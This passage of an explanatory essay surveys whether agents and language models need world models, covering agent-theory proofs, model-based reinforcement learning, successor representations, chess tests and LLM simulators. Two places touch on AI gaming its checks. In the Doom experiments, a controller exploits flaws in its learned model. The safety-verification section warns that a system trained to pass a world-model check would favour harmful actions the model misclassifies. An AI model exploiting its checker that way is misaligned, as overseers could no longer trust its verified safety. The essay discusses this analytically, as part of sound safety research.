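| 5 | 15% | 85% | South |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | South |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | North |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | North |

With 10 attempts, a perfect traveller switches from south to north at k = 7. The procedure subtracts one half from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the traveller switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating this for every place, move and outcome recovers the whole map, including its probabilities.

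A worse traveller gives a less precise answer. One whose chance of success is only guaranteed to be half the best possible (δ = 0.5) might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt takes two steps and the first move adds one. For a perfect traveller at the drawbridge, the bound is about 0.14 with ten attempts and 0.05 with 100. The bound is zero for a street that is always open, because a traveller who bet against crossing it would certainly fail.

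An agent does not need a world model if it pursues only goals that are one step away. For example, a traveller at B2 who wants to reach B3 in one move should go east whether the bridge works 70% of the time or 20%, because no other move leads there. Such an agent needs to know which move is best for each goal, but not how likely that move is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind behaves in a way that puts no limits on what any single transition probability could be.

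The procedure was tested on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, so the procedure works in some cases the proof doesn't cover. But the agents planned with a built-in model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover such a model, and doesn't show that agents built without one would form it.

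### Weaker premises

Two later papers relax the premises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because, in the drawbridge example, a traveller who tossed a coin for the first move and then did everything else perfectly would succeed half the time. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the traveller always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though its first move reveals nothing about the bridge.

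*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average, which makes the guarantee weaker. One part of the possible error shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part, proportional to the agent's average shortfall, remains. Nayebi also shows that agents that can't see the whole state need a memory that separates histories with clearly different prospects. What an agent must represent depends on its tasks, since no theorem can show that it needs to make distinctions its goals never test.

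### From choices to what is inside

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The agent in the drawbridge example, for instance, could be a pair of lookup tables that does no planning.

One table would list the best first move for each place, direction, outcome and value of k. With nine places, four directions, nine outcomes and ten values of k, it would have 3,240 entries. The other would give the next move from each place to each destination and have 72 entries. An agent that followed these tables would achieve the questioner's goals as often as possible, and the questioner could recover an accurate map from the agent. But if an engineer wanted the agent to act as though the bridge worked 90% of the time, four entries in the first table would have to change separately, whereas a map has one number for the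 bridge. The tables contain the right information but fail the exploitation condition, because no part of the agent uses the structure of the streets.

The theorem still shows that filling in these tables requires enough information to determine the transition probabilities. An agent therefore can't learn to achieve such goals without learning at least that much about the world, though the theorem doesn't restrict how the agent stores that information.

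The theorems show that the agent's choices imply the transition probabilities, just as the list of routes implied the 12 streets. They don't establish that the agent has either an explicit or an implicit world model, because a separate simulator, a network with an internal map and a large enough table would all satisfy them. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result favours designs with an explicit model, because agents can't avoid learning a model. But if a capable agent learns the information anyway, adding a separate module needs another justification, such as making the model easier to inspect.

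Lookup tables become much less plausible as the range of goals grows. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that could achieve all of them would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. This is the same bottleneck Wentworth describes. The smaller thing might be a map or a large set of heuristics like the ones in Othello-GPT, and we can only tell which with evidence from inside the agent.

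Richens and colleagues also argue that testing for a model by changing a network's activations risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent will adapt correctly to the change, which already requires a causal model. The objection would be fair if researchers assumed this, but in the Othello and taxi experiments they measured whether the networks adapted correctly, and the networks could have failed.

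### The world as its own model

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who gave up on hand-built models in the 1980s, thought that robots should look at the world instead of consulting an internal model of it. He wrote that they need to sense the world appropriately and often enough. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory at MIT, wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans without a stored map of them. Such a robot has no map that can become outdated, so if someone moves a chair, it will see the chair in its new place.

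In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder gave an even simpler example, the governor that James Watt adapted for steam engines. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. A device could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but van Gelder argued that the governor does none of this. In his view, the angle of the arms doesn't represent the engine's speed, because the two continuously affect each other.

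The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it as a stand-in. This seems right by the standard for operational use. At a steady rate of rotation ω, the angle θ of arms of length l satisfies cos θ = g/(lω²), where g is the strength of gravity, so a faster engine means a wider angle. The valve responds to the angle, and the governor works because the angle follows the speed. But the angle represents only one feature of the present state. Nothing in the governor represents how the engine will respond to a heavier load, so van Gelder's example still shows that good control doesn't require a model of transitions.

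The governor, however, can't act until the speed has already changed. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation inferior and contrast it with a cow's response to a stream of icy air. The temperature in the cow's brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces more heat in advance. Even this may not need a model, since a fixed connection from cold skin to more heat would be enough. A model becomes more useful when many different disturbances call for different responses.

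The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind.

| Example | Goals | What the agent can go by when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's governor | One, fixed | The present speed |
| Brooks's can-collecting robot | A few, fixed | What its sensors detect nearby |
| The agent betting on the lamp | One, in many changed environments | A description of the change |
| The traveller at the drawbridge | Many, each with several steps | The present place, but not the results of future attempts |

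Brooks's advice can't help the traveller at the drawbridge. The traveller's first move commits them to one option before they have tried any, and no sensor can detect the result of an attempt that hasn't happened yet. If the traveller could try the bridge a hundred times before choosing, a record of those attempts would be enough, but that record would itself be a small model of the bridge. But much of what animals and robots do is more like collecting cans, where they can see most of what matters and correct a mistake on the next step.

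### Do language models need one?

Elan Barenholtz, who compared Llama's map with word embeddings, extends Brooks's argument to language models and people. "An LLM stores no facts, no model of the world," according to the introduction to Barenholtz's essay *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*. An LLM generates one word at a time and feeds each word back in to produce the next. Barenholtz argues that the brain works similarly, and that a door's apparent distance is a cue for moving through it, not part of a picture of the room. Barenholtz asks why, if the light reaching the eyes carries enough information to reconstruct the room, the brain would not use that information to act directly.

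One reason for a system to build a world model is that reconstructing a room once may be easier than working out every action directly from the light reaching its sensors. Othello-GPT computes the state of the board even though the list of moves already determines it, and its predictions depend on that computed state. Computing the state as an intermediate step is useful when many different outputs depend on it.

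The argument also applies better to walking towards a door than to answering a written question. The person walking can see the door, but a question about Nikola Tesla doesn't contain the age at which he died. Gemini 3 Pro often answered questions that depended on such facts without looking anything up, so the information had to be in its weights. If "stores no facts" means only that the weights don't contain a list of sentences, the claim is true but doesn't rule out a world model.

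Barenholtz's own experiments support a more modest conclusion, that a probe can find a rough map where no network has computed one. In the newest experiment, Barenholtz gave each place a fixed set of numbers learned from the text and links around its Wikipedia article. A linear probe on these numbers predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama-2 model. The typical error was 2,450 kilometres, compared with about 760 for Llama. Barenholtz writes in the same paper that these results don't show that language models lack world models, and that interventions like those on Othello-GPT are outside its scope.

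The essay most needs to explain the evidence from interventions. The taxi network trained on random walks also produced one move at a time and read each move back in, but editing the taxi's position in its activations usually changed its next turn to match the new position. A network can use both its earlier outputs and a world model to choose its next move, as this one did.

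## Systems built with a separate world model

The networks described so far had no separate part for a world model, so researchers had to search for one inside them. Engineers can also build the model separately. The main argument for this design is that an agent can keep its model when its goal changes. The theorems about capable agents don't favour this design.

Most of these models share a few parts, which Oh describes in general form. An encoder turns each observation, such as a frame of video, into a short list of numbers, z. A transition function predicts the next z from the agent's action, the current z and a running summary of the past, h. A reward predictor estimates how many points the agent will get at each step.

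To produce a rollout, the agent encodes the present frame, picks an action, predicts the next z, and feeds this prediction back in as if it had come from a real frame. It can compare plans by running each one through the model and adding up the predicted rewards,

r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ²r<sub>3</sub> + …,

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With four possible moves there are more than a million sequences of ten moves, so planners try only the promising ones. Alternatively, an agent can practise on rollouts in advance and then act without consulting the model.

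### What the models leave out

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the parts one after another, using recordings of 10,000 games played with random actions. In a car-racing game, their encoder reduced each frame to 32 numbers, and a controller with only 867 adjustable weights chose how to steer, accelerate and brake. Only the controller received the scores, so the world model contained no information about reward. The controller read the summary h, which carries information about what is likely to happen next, but ran no rollouts while driving. Reading h raised its average score from 632 to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game.

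In a second game, based on Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs. The model also predicted whether the player would die, and the controller trained entirely on the model's rollouts. The controller then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, where 750 counts as success, even though the model did not reliably reproduce the number of monsters in the room.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) describes MuZero, a system whose learned model predicts only the reward for a move, the total reward to expect afterwards, and the moves that a search would probably choose. The model's internal state doesn't have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. MuZero runs 800 simulations before each move in a board game. It matched AlphaZero, which had the rules built in, at chess and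 shogi, and played slightly better than AlphaZero at Go.

MuZero is a borderline case of an explicit model. Its transition function is a separate part that an engineer can run, but nothing ensures that a person can read the states it predicts. Those states may omit features of a game that have never affected the score, so the model may be of little help with a new goal that depends on such a feature.

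The Dreamer agents predict images and rewards. Their encoder also uses the summary of the past to interpret each frame, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber's encoded each frame separately. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the current version, Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first imitated people and then improved by practising on rollouts, without playing the real game during training. In hour-long tests, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent that learned only from recordings had found a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

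People can play inside Dreamer 4's model as if it were the game. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so a house may look different when the player returns to it a minute later. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change for no reason.

In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the model on video of the whole game but included the players' actions only for the main region. In the other two regions, which have different landscapes and materials, the model still gained 76% or 80%, depending on the measure, of the accuracy that including all the actions would have added. Much of what it had learned about the effects of actions therefore carried over to these regions, but a model trained without any video of one of them predicted that region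 poorly.

### When a reward moves

Many successful agents have no separate model. They store an action value, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. A common method, Q-learning, corrects the value after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and η sets how quickly the agent learns. The stored number doesn't show which state comes next or where the reward came from.

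Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a blue room worth 10 points, the right door leads to a red room worth 4, and entering either room ends the visit. An agent that plans with a model and an agent that stores action values will both learn to go left. Someone then makes the red room worth 10 points and the blue room worth nothing, and shows both agents the rooms without letting them use the doors.

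The planner changes the rewards for the two rooms in its model. Its rollouts now give 0 points for the left door and 10 for the right, so it goes right on its next visit. The other agent's values for the two doors are still 10 and 4, because it hasn't used either door since the change. It goes left and gets nothing, which lowers the left door's value from 10 to 5 if η is one half. Since 5 is still more than 4, it goes left again, which lowers the value to 2.5, and it goes right on the third visit. Relearning usually takes longer when the reward is several rooms away, because each update corrects a value using only the next state.

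*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the main advantage of a model. The town map had the same advantage over the list of routes when a street closed.

*Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea that animals plan routes on an internal map to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food. They put food at the end on the eleventh day, and by the next day the rats made about as few wrong turns as others that had found food there all along. If the rats had stored only action values, they would have had nothing useful to draw on when the food appeared.

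### Between a model and a list of values

The rats may not have planned, however. In 1993, Peter Dayan proposed a way of storing predictions that falls between a model and a list of values, called the successor representation. For each state s, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state s′ from there, with later visits counting less:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γ<sup>t</sup> · 1(s<sub>t+1</sub> = s′) ].

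The term 1(…) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that time and 0 otherwise. The agent stores the reward for each state, R(s′), separately. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

When a reward moves, the agent updates R and computes the new values with a single sum, without rollouts. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* reports that simulated agents of this kind learn faster after exploring without a reward, much as the rats did.

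The successor representation is the matrix M = T(I − γT)<sup>−1</sup>, where T is the table of one-step transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor and I is the identity matrix. It doesn't store transitions individually, so one changed transition can alter many entries in M. An agent that learns M from experience has to revisit the affected states to correct those entries.

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) describes an experiment that tested people on both kinds of change. Participants learned that item 1 led to item 3, then item 5 and $10, while item 2 led to item 4, then item 6 and $1. In one condition, the rewards changed so that item 5 paid $1 and item 6 paid $10. In the other, the transitions changed so that item 3 led to item 6 and item 4 led to item 5. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* explains, participants saw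 only the later part of each sequence while learning about these changes, and then chose between the two starting items. Item 2 was now the better choice in both conditions.

The table shows the values that three kinds of agent would give items 1 and 2, ignoring the discount for later rewards.

| Agent | At first | After the rewards change | After the transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a model | $10 and $1 | $1 and $10 | $1 and $10 |
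| Successor representation | $10 and $1 | $1 and $10 | $10 and $1 |
| Stored action values | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 | $10 and $1 |

The successor representation fails when the transitions change because its entry for item 1 still predicts a visit to item 5. People adapted significantly better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, but they had some success with changed transitions too. A perfect planner would do equally well on both, so people may combine several methods, or correct their stored predictions by mentally replaying old sequences.

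The successor representation can fail even when only the reward changes, because M counts expected visits under the agent's current policy. If an agent has always turned left at a junction, M predicts no visits to the room on the right, so moving a reward there won't raise the value of the states that lead to the junction.

Passing a test that changes the environment's transitions is better evidence of a world model than passing one that changes its rewards, because an agent can pass the reward test with a record of where it usually ends up.

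### Planning without a planning module

A neural network trained without a separate world model might still form plans internally, which a table of action values can't do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

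Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Probes on the network's activations did far better than probes on the board itself. Across the whole board, the activation probes' predictions formed paths that connected boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these paths from both ends and to replace a route that turned out to be blocked, although the evidence comes from individual examples.

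The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the correct first step to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Plan that the researchers edited | Layer | With the probe's directions | With random directions |
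|---|---|---|---|
| The player's path | First | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's path | Third | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | First | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's path | Third | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved when the network had extra time before acting. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the probes predicted its later actions more accurately. During training, this extra time began to help the network solve more puzzles at about the stage when the probes could read its plans.

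This is strong evidence that the network plans, but weaker evidence that it has a model of transitions. The probes decode what the network is going to do, not what would happen if it did something else. The network must use some information about how boxes move to reject a blocked route, but that information could be many local rules, like those in Othello-GPT.

A separate model isn't always the better way to plan, either. Bush and colleagues note that networks of this type outperform MuZero at Sokoban. MuZero also depends less on its model than its design suggests. After training, it played Atari games well with only one simulation per move, so its network for choosing moves had probably learned much of what its earlier searches had found.

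### Errors that build up, and errors that planners find

A rollout feeds each prediction into the next, so errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, only 37% of its 100-step rollouts would be free of one. To limit this, Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to the past frames given to its model, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Liu and colleagues used a similar method for planetary orbits. Dreamer 4 also estimates the total reward to expect after a rollout ends, so it doesn't have to run the model to the end of the game.

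Planners create a further problem because they search for whatever scores well in the model, which can include actions that score well only because the model is wrong. In early experiments with the game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from firing and made half-formed fireballs disappear, but this didn't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

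Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by raising the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random scores about 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. At 0.10, this was because the model's monsters never fired, whatever the player did, so almost any behaviour earned close to the maximum of 2,100, with no trick needed.

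Considering more plans can make the problem worse even when a model's errors are random. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, using estimates with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one point. It will pick the plan with the most favorable error, so on average that plan will look about 2.5 points better than it is.

In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as a perfect one even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations brought little improvement. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that planning failed completely in the games Lunar Lander and Breakout when researchers removed the learned preferences that normally steer MuZero's search towards familiar moves. The model also became less accurate for behaviour unlike that in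 its training data.

This weakens the main argument for a separate model. A new goal is most likely to need a new model-based plan when it calls for unfamiliar behaviour, but a learned model is least reliable in those cases. Dreamer 4 avoids some of the model's errors by penalising its agent for straying too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation, but this penalty also makes it harder for the agent to find new strategies.

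### Checking AI systems against a model

A separate model could also help people check what an AI system will do. Yang (2026) suggests in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that agents that operate computers should train in a learned imitation of a computer and the internet, where they can't spend real money. Developers could also test the agents there before release.

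*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs as well as tests to check the safety of AI systems. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof might show that the probability of a violation is below some limit. It can cover every situation in the model, whereas tests cover only the situations that someone tried.

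Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of check in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system could then estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose one theory, with a 99% probability, implies that an action is harmless, and another, with a 1% probability, implies a 50% chance of disaster. The overall risk is 0.5%, so a system with a limit of 0.1% would block the action, but one that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

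One objection to both proposals is that any model of the open world that people could check would be too inaccurate. A proof that a robot will never knock anyone over is unreliable if the model leaves out children who run into the room. For an AI system that talks to people, the model would have to cover how they react. Learned simulators can cover more of the world than hand-written ones, but they are harder to check. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) warns that generated 3D scenes can look right while containing objects that pass through themselves or have the wrong scale, which leads to nonsensical physics. Worse, if an AI system were trained to pass the check, its training would favour any harmful action that the model wrongly classed as safe, as with the controller in the Doom game.

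One reply is that many useful systems don't act in the open world. A model for a system that controls a chemical plant can leave out most of human life, and language models may make such models easier to write as code. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models by how much safety they would provide, with a black-box simulator learned from data ranking low and a model that human experts have fully audited ranking higher.

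Another reply is that a model can use cautious bounds instead of exact figures. If engineers are confident that the drawbridge in the town works between 50% and 90% of the time, and that attempts are independent, they can prove that a traveller who tries three times has at least an 87.5% chance of getting across. The proof holds for any figure in that range, so they don't need to know that the true one is 70%. Engineers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs, and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the two diverge.

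These replies are convincing for a chemical plant, where engineers already know most of what can go wrong, but less so for an AI system that acts freely in the world. A range of probabilities for the drawbridge doesn't account for a traveller who bribes its operator, and monitoring may detect a problem only after the harm is done. Scientist AI wouldn't need a proof, but at least one of its theories would have to predict the harm. If every theory left out how an action causes harm, the system's risk estimate would be low however carefully it weighed the theories.

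## Stating rules and applying them in language models

People can check a separate world model by reading or running it. Asking a language model to state the rules of a game may not reveal the rules it follows. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight in chess. ChatGPT correctly answered no and explained why, but a reader had sent Marcus a game in which it tried to make that move.

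In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer Yossi Kreinin (yosefk, 2025) found a similar failure by playing weak moves that would rarely have appeared in a model's training data. Around the tenth move, the model tried to move a knight that wasn't there. When Kreinin repeated the experiment in August 2025, the model lost track of the board by the ninth move. The games between language models in The Spectator's *LLM chess* followed the same pattern. Almost all began with the Sicilian defence, a popular opening, and the serious errors came later.

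Marcus defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things, and concludes that language models have none. But an illegal move can have several causes, as it did in the chess networks trained only on moves. Kreinin's missing knight suggests that the board was represented incorrectly. In another of Marcus's examples, however, OpenAI's model o3 tried to capture a piece with a pawn that was shielding its own king from the enemy queen. The model could have represented every piece in the right place and still missed that the pawn wasn't free to move.

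### Newer models at the chessboard

By July 2026, the best models could usually finish a chess game without making an illegal move. *ChessBench* (2026), an AI-written summary of a chess benchmark, lists a coherence score for each model, calculated by multiplying the share of its moves that are legal by the share of its games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored 0.915, GPT-5.5 0.890, Claude Fable 5 0.764 and o3 0.716. GPT-5.4 therefore played at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move. If it made 40 moves per game and its errors were independent, at most about one move in 450 was illegal. People who know the rules probably do better, though they also make illegal moves, and tournaments have penalties for them. These scores predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

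The same summary reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time by itself and 73% of the time when it had a list of the legal moves. Even with the list, 27% of its moves were illegal. Picking a move from a list doesn't require a board, so part of the failure must have another cause, such as not following the instructions or writing the move in the wrong format. The list also replaces both the board and the rules, so the improvement doesn't show which of them the model lacked.

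Language models have also played chess badly for reasons other than losing track of the board. Epoch AI (2025) gave models a written description of each position and asked for the best move. In December 2025, every leading model scored below 40%. *LLM Chess* (2025) tested over 50 models and let them request the legal moves at any time. Only the strongest reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, consistently beat an opponent that moved at random.

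Kreinin concluded from chess that if language models can't track the pieces after reading so much about the game, they will never manage large code bases "autonomously", because that would take a model of the program. So far, the evidence is against this prediction. By late 2026, AI agents often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Developers have put great effort into improving their models at code, but as Kreinin had pointed out, they made no such effort with chess. I therefore consider illegal chess moves weak evidence about subjects that training covers better.

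### Right answers with wrong explanations

Language models can also respond to the right features of a problem when they can't reliably give the exact answer. *LLMs have "mental" models* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested language models on drawings of pulley systems. The models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the number of times it multiplies the force of a pull. Their exact answers were only slightly better than chance, but their estimates rose and fell with the true values. The estimates also depended on the number of ropes and pulleys, which affects mechanical advantage, and not on the thickness of the rope or the height of the ceiling, which don't.

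In a second study, the models compared two pulley systems, one of which was a fake that couldn't lift anything because its parts weren't connected. They correctly chose the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In their explanations, however, they treated both systems as connected and counted the supporting ropes in each. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that is separate from the reasoning they write down.

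The models may instead have responded to a superficial difference between the drawings. A harder test would be to cut one rope in a working system, so that it looks almost the same but can't lift the load. Either way, the written explanation was a poor guide to how the models chose, much as a fluent speaker may correctly reject a sentence but give the wrong rule for rejecting it.

### Writing the state down

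Writing can do more than describe an answer. Suppose box 1 holds a key, box 2 a coin and box 3 a ring, and someone repeatedly swaps the contents of two boxes.

| Step | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | key | coin | ring |
| Swap 1 and 2 | coin | key | ring |
| Swap 2 and 3 | coin | ring | key |
| Swap 1 and 3 | key | ring | coin |
| Swap 1 and 2 | ring | key | coin |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one instruction. A model that writes out the rows has to apply the rule for a single swap four times, while one that answers immediately has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps in a fixed number of layers, however many swaps there are. Writing the state down also lets the first layer read the finished result as input. Othello-GPT could not write down its board state in this way.

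The model can also write a program and have a computer run it:

```
boxes = {1: "key", 2: "coin", 3: "ring"}
for i, j in [(1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3), (1, 2)]:
    boxes[i], boxes[j] = boxes[j], boxes[i]
```

The computer is as reliable on the thousandth swap as on the first. If box 3 turned out to be glued shut, one more line of code could make the program skip any swap involving that box, and the program would then correctly leave the key in box 1.

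| How the model answers | Where the state is | Where the rule for changing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | In the activations | In the weights |
| Step by step in writing | In the text | In the weights |
| With a program | In the program's memory | In the program's code |

Step-by-step reasoning thus makes the state explicit but leaves the transitions implicit. A program makes both explicit, though, as the Tortoise showed, something still has to carry out the instructions.

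Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found a case in which models needed the state written out even though they already seemed to represent it. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, then showed models a long random walk in which each word's square was next to the previous word's square. In four open models, the activations came to reflect the grid, as those for words on neighbouring squares grew more alike. The prompt then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word.

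The open models scored only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. Some of them scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if researchers can decode it but it plays no causal role in the answer. They didn't edit the activations to test this directly, but they found that the words' activations matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, which suggests that the models weren't carrying the map over to the new task.

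They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these did much better when the squares formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models scored at or near 100% when they had the coordinates. Written reasoning can therefore fail to produce a usable map. Removing it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but sometimes made the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash much better.

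### Language models as simulators

If a model can update a written state, it can stand in for the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the history of an agent's actions in a text environment and asked them to predict the environment's next response. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in three of the five environments.

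| Model | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | Science experiments (SciWorld) | Online shop (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35 | 13 | 46 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67 | 49 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65 | 57 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77 | 73 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the environment | 99.9 | 98.6 | 79 |

Much of GPT-5's improvement probably came from seeing the wording of the environment's responses, since it can hardly have learned how a household works from three examples. The scores without examples therefore understate what the models knew. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, learned from 40,000 recorded sessions in each of the first two environments and 70,000 in the shop. In the first two, it also received a full description of the starting state, which an agent in the environment wouldn't have.

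Because errors build up over a rollout, Li and colleagues also let agents complete whole tasks inside the simulator and then replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. With Qwen as the simulator, this ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments and 0.67 for the shop. The shop is harder to simulate because knowing how shops work does not reveal which products a search will return. When rollouts began with real search results, the ratio for agents based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

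The household simulator also worked well with new room layouts and new types of room, which is good evidence that it had learned transitions rather than particular rooms. It did less well with unfamiliar behaviour from agents. All the training sessions came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents took actions that GPT-4o rarely would. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, training on sessions from four agents other than GPT-4o-mini raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49 to 0.81. The taxi networks likewise learned a better map from random walks than from efficient routes.

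Agents in the shop could also use the simulator to check a purchase before making it, since a purchase ends the task. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%, but with up to 50 it rose only to 26%. Li and colleagues think that repeated checks change the context in which the agent chooses its actions. More checks also give an agent more chances to find a purchase that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed. Planners had the same problem with learned models of video games.

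These world models are explicit in the engineer's sense, because each is a separate simulator that predicts states in plain English, although Li and colleagues call them implicit.

### Finding hidden rules by asking questions

Qwen needed thousands of sessions to learn each environment. *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world by choosing their own questions. Each world was a finite automaton, a machine that reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed set of states, and then accepts or rejects the word. For example, a machine that accepts exactly the words containing a "b" needs two states, "no b so far" and "b seen". The agent could ask whether the machine accepts a particular word or propose a complete automaton. If the proposal was wrong, the agent received a word that one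 machine accepts and the other rejects.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved this example with three proposals. It first proposed a machine that rejects every word and learned that the hidden machine accepts "bba". It then proposed one that accepts every word and learned that the hidden machine rejects "aaa". Its third proposal, a machine that accepts words containing a "b", was correct. L*, a classic algorithm for this problem, took six queries, and another algorithm called TTT took nine.

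Guessing becomes much harder as the number of states grows. With two letters and four states, there are about a million ways to choose the transitions and the accepting states. With nine states, there are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, although many of these describe the same machine with its states renumbered.

Menaged and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of six models, identified 85% of automata with four or five states. Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at only some of the steps, identified 15%, and three models run without written reasoning, including GPT-5.4, identified none. With eight or nine states, no model identified more than 25%, while the algorithms L* and TTT always succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did identify one of these larger automata, it used about 46% more queries than TTT.

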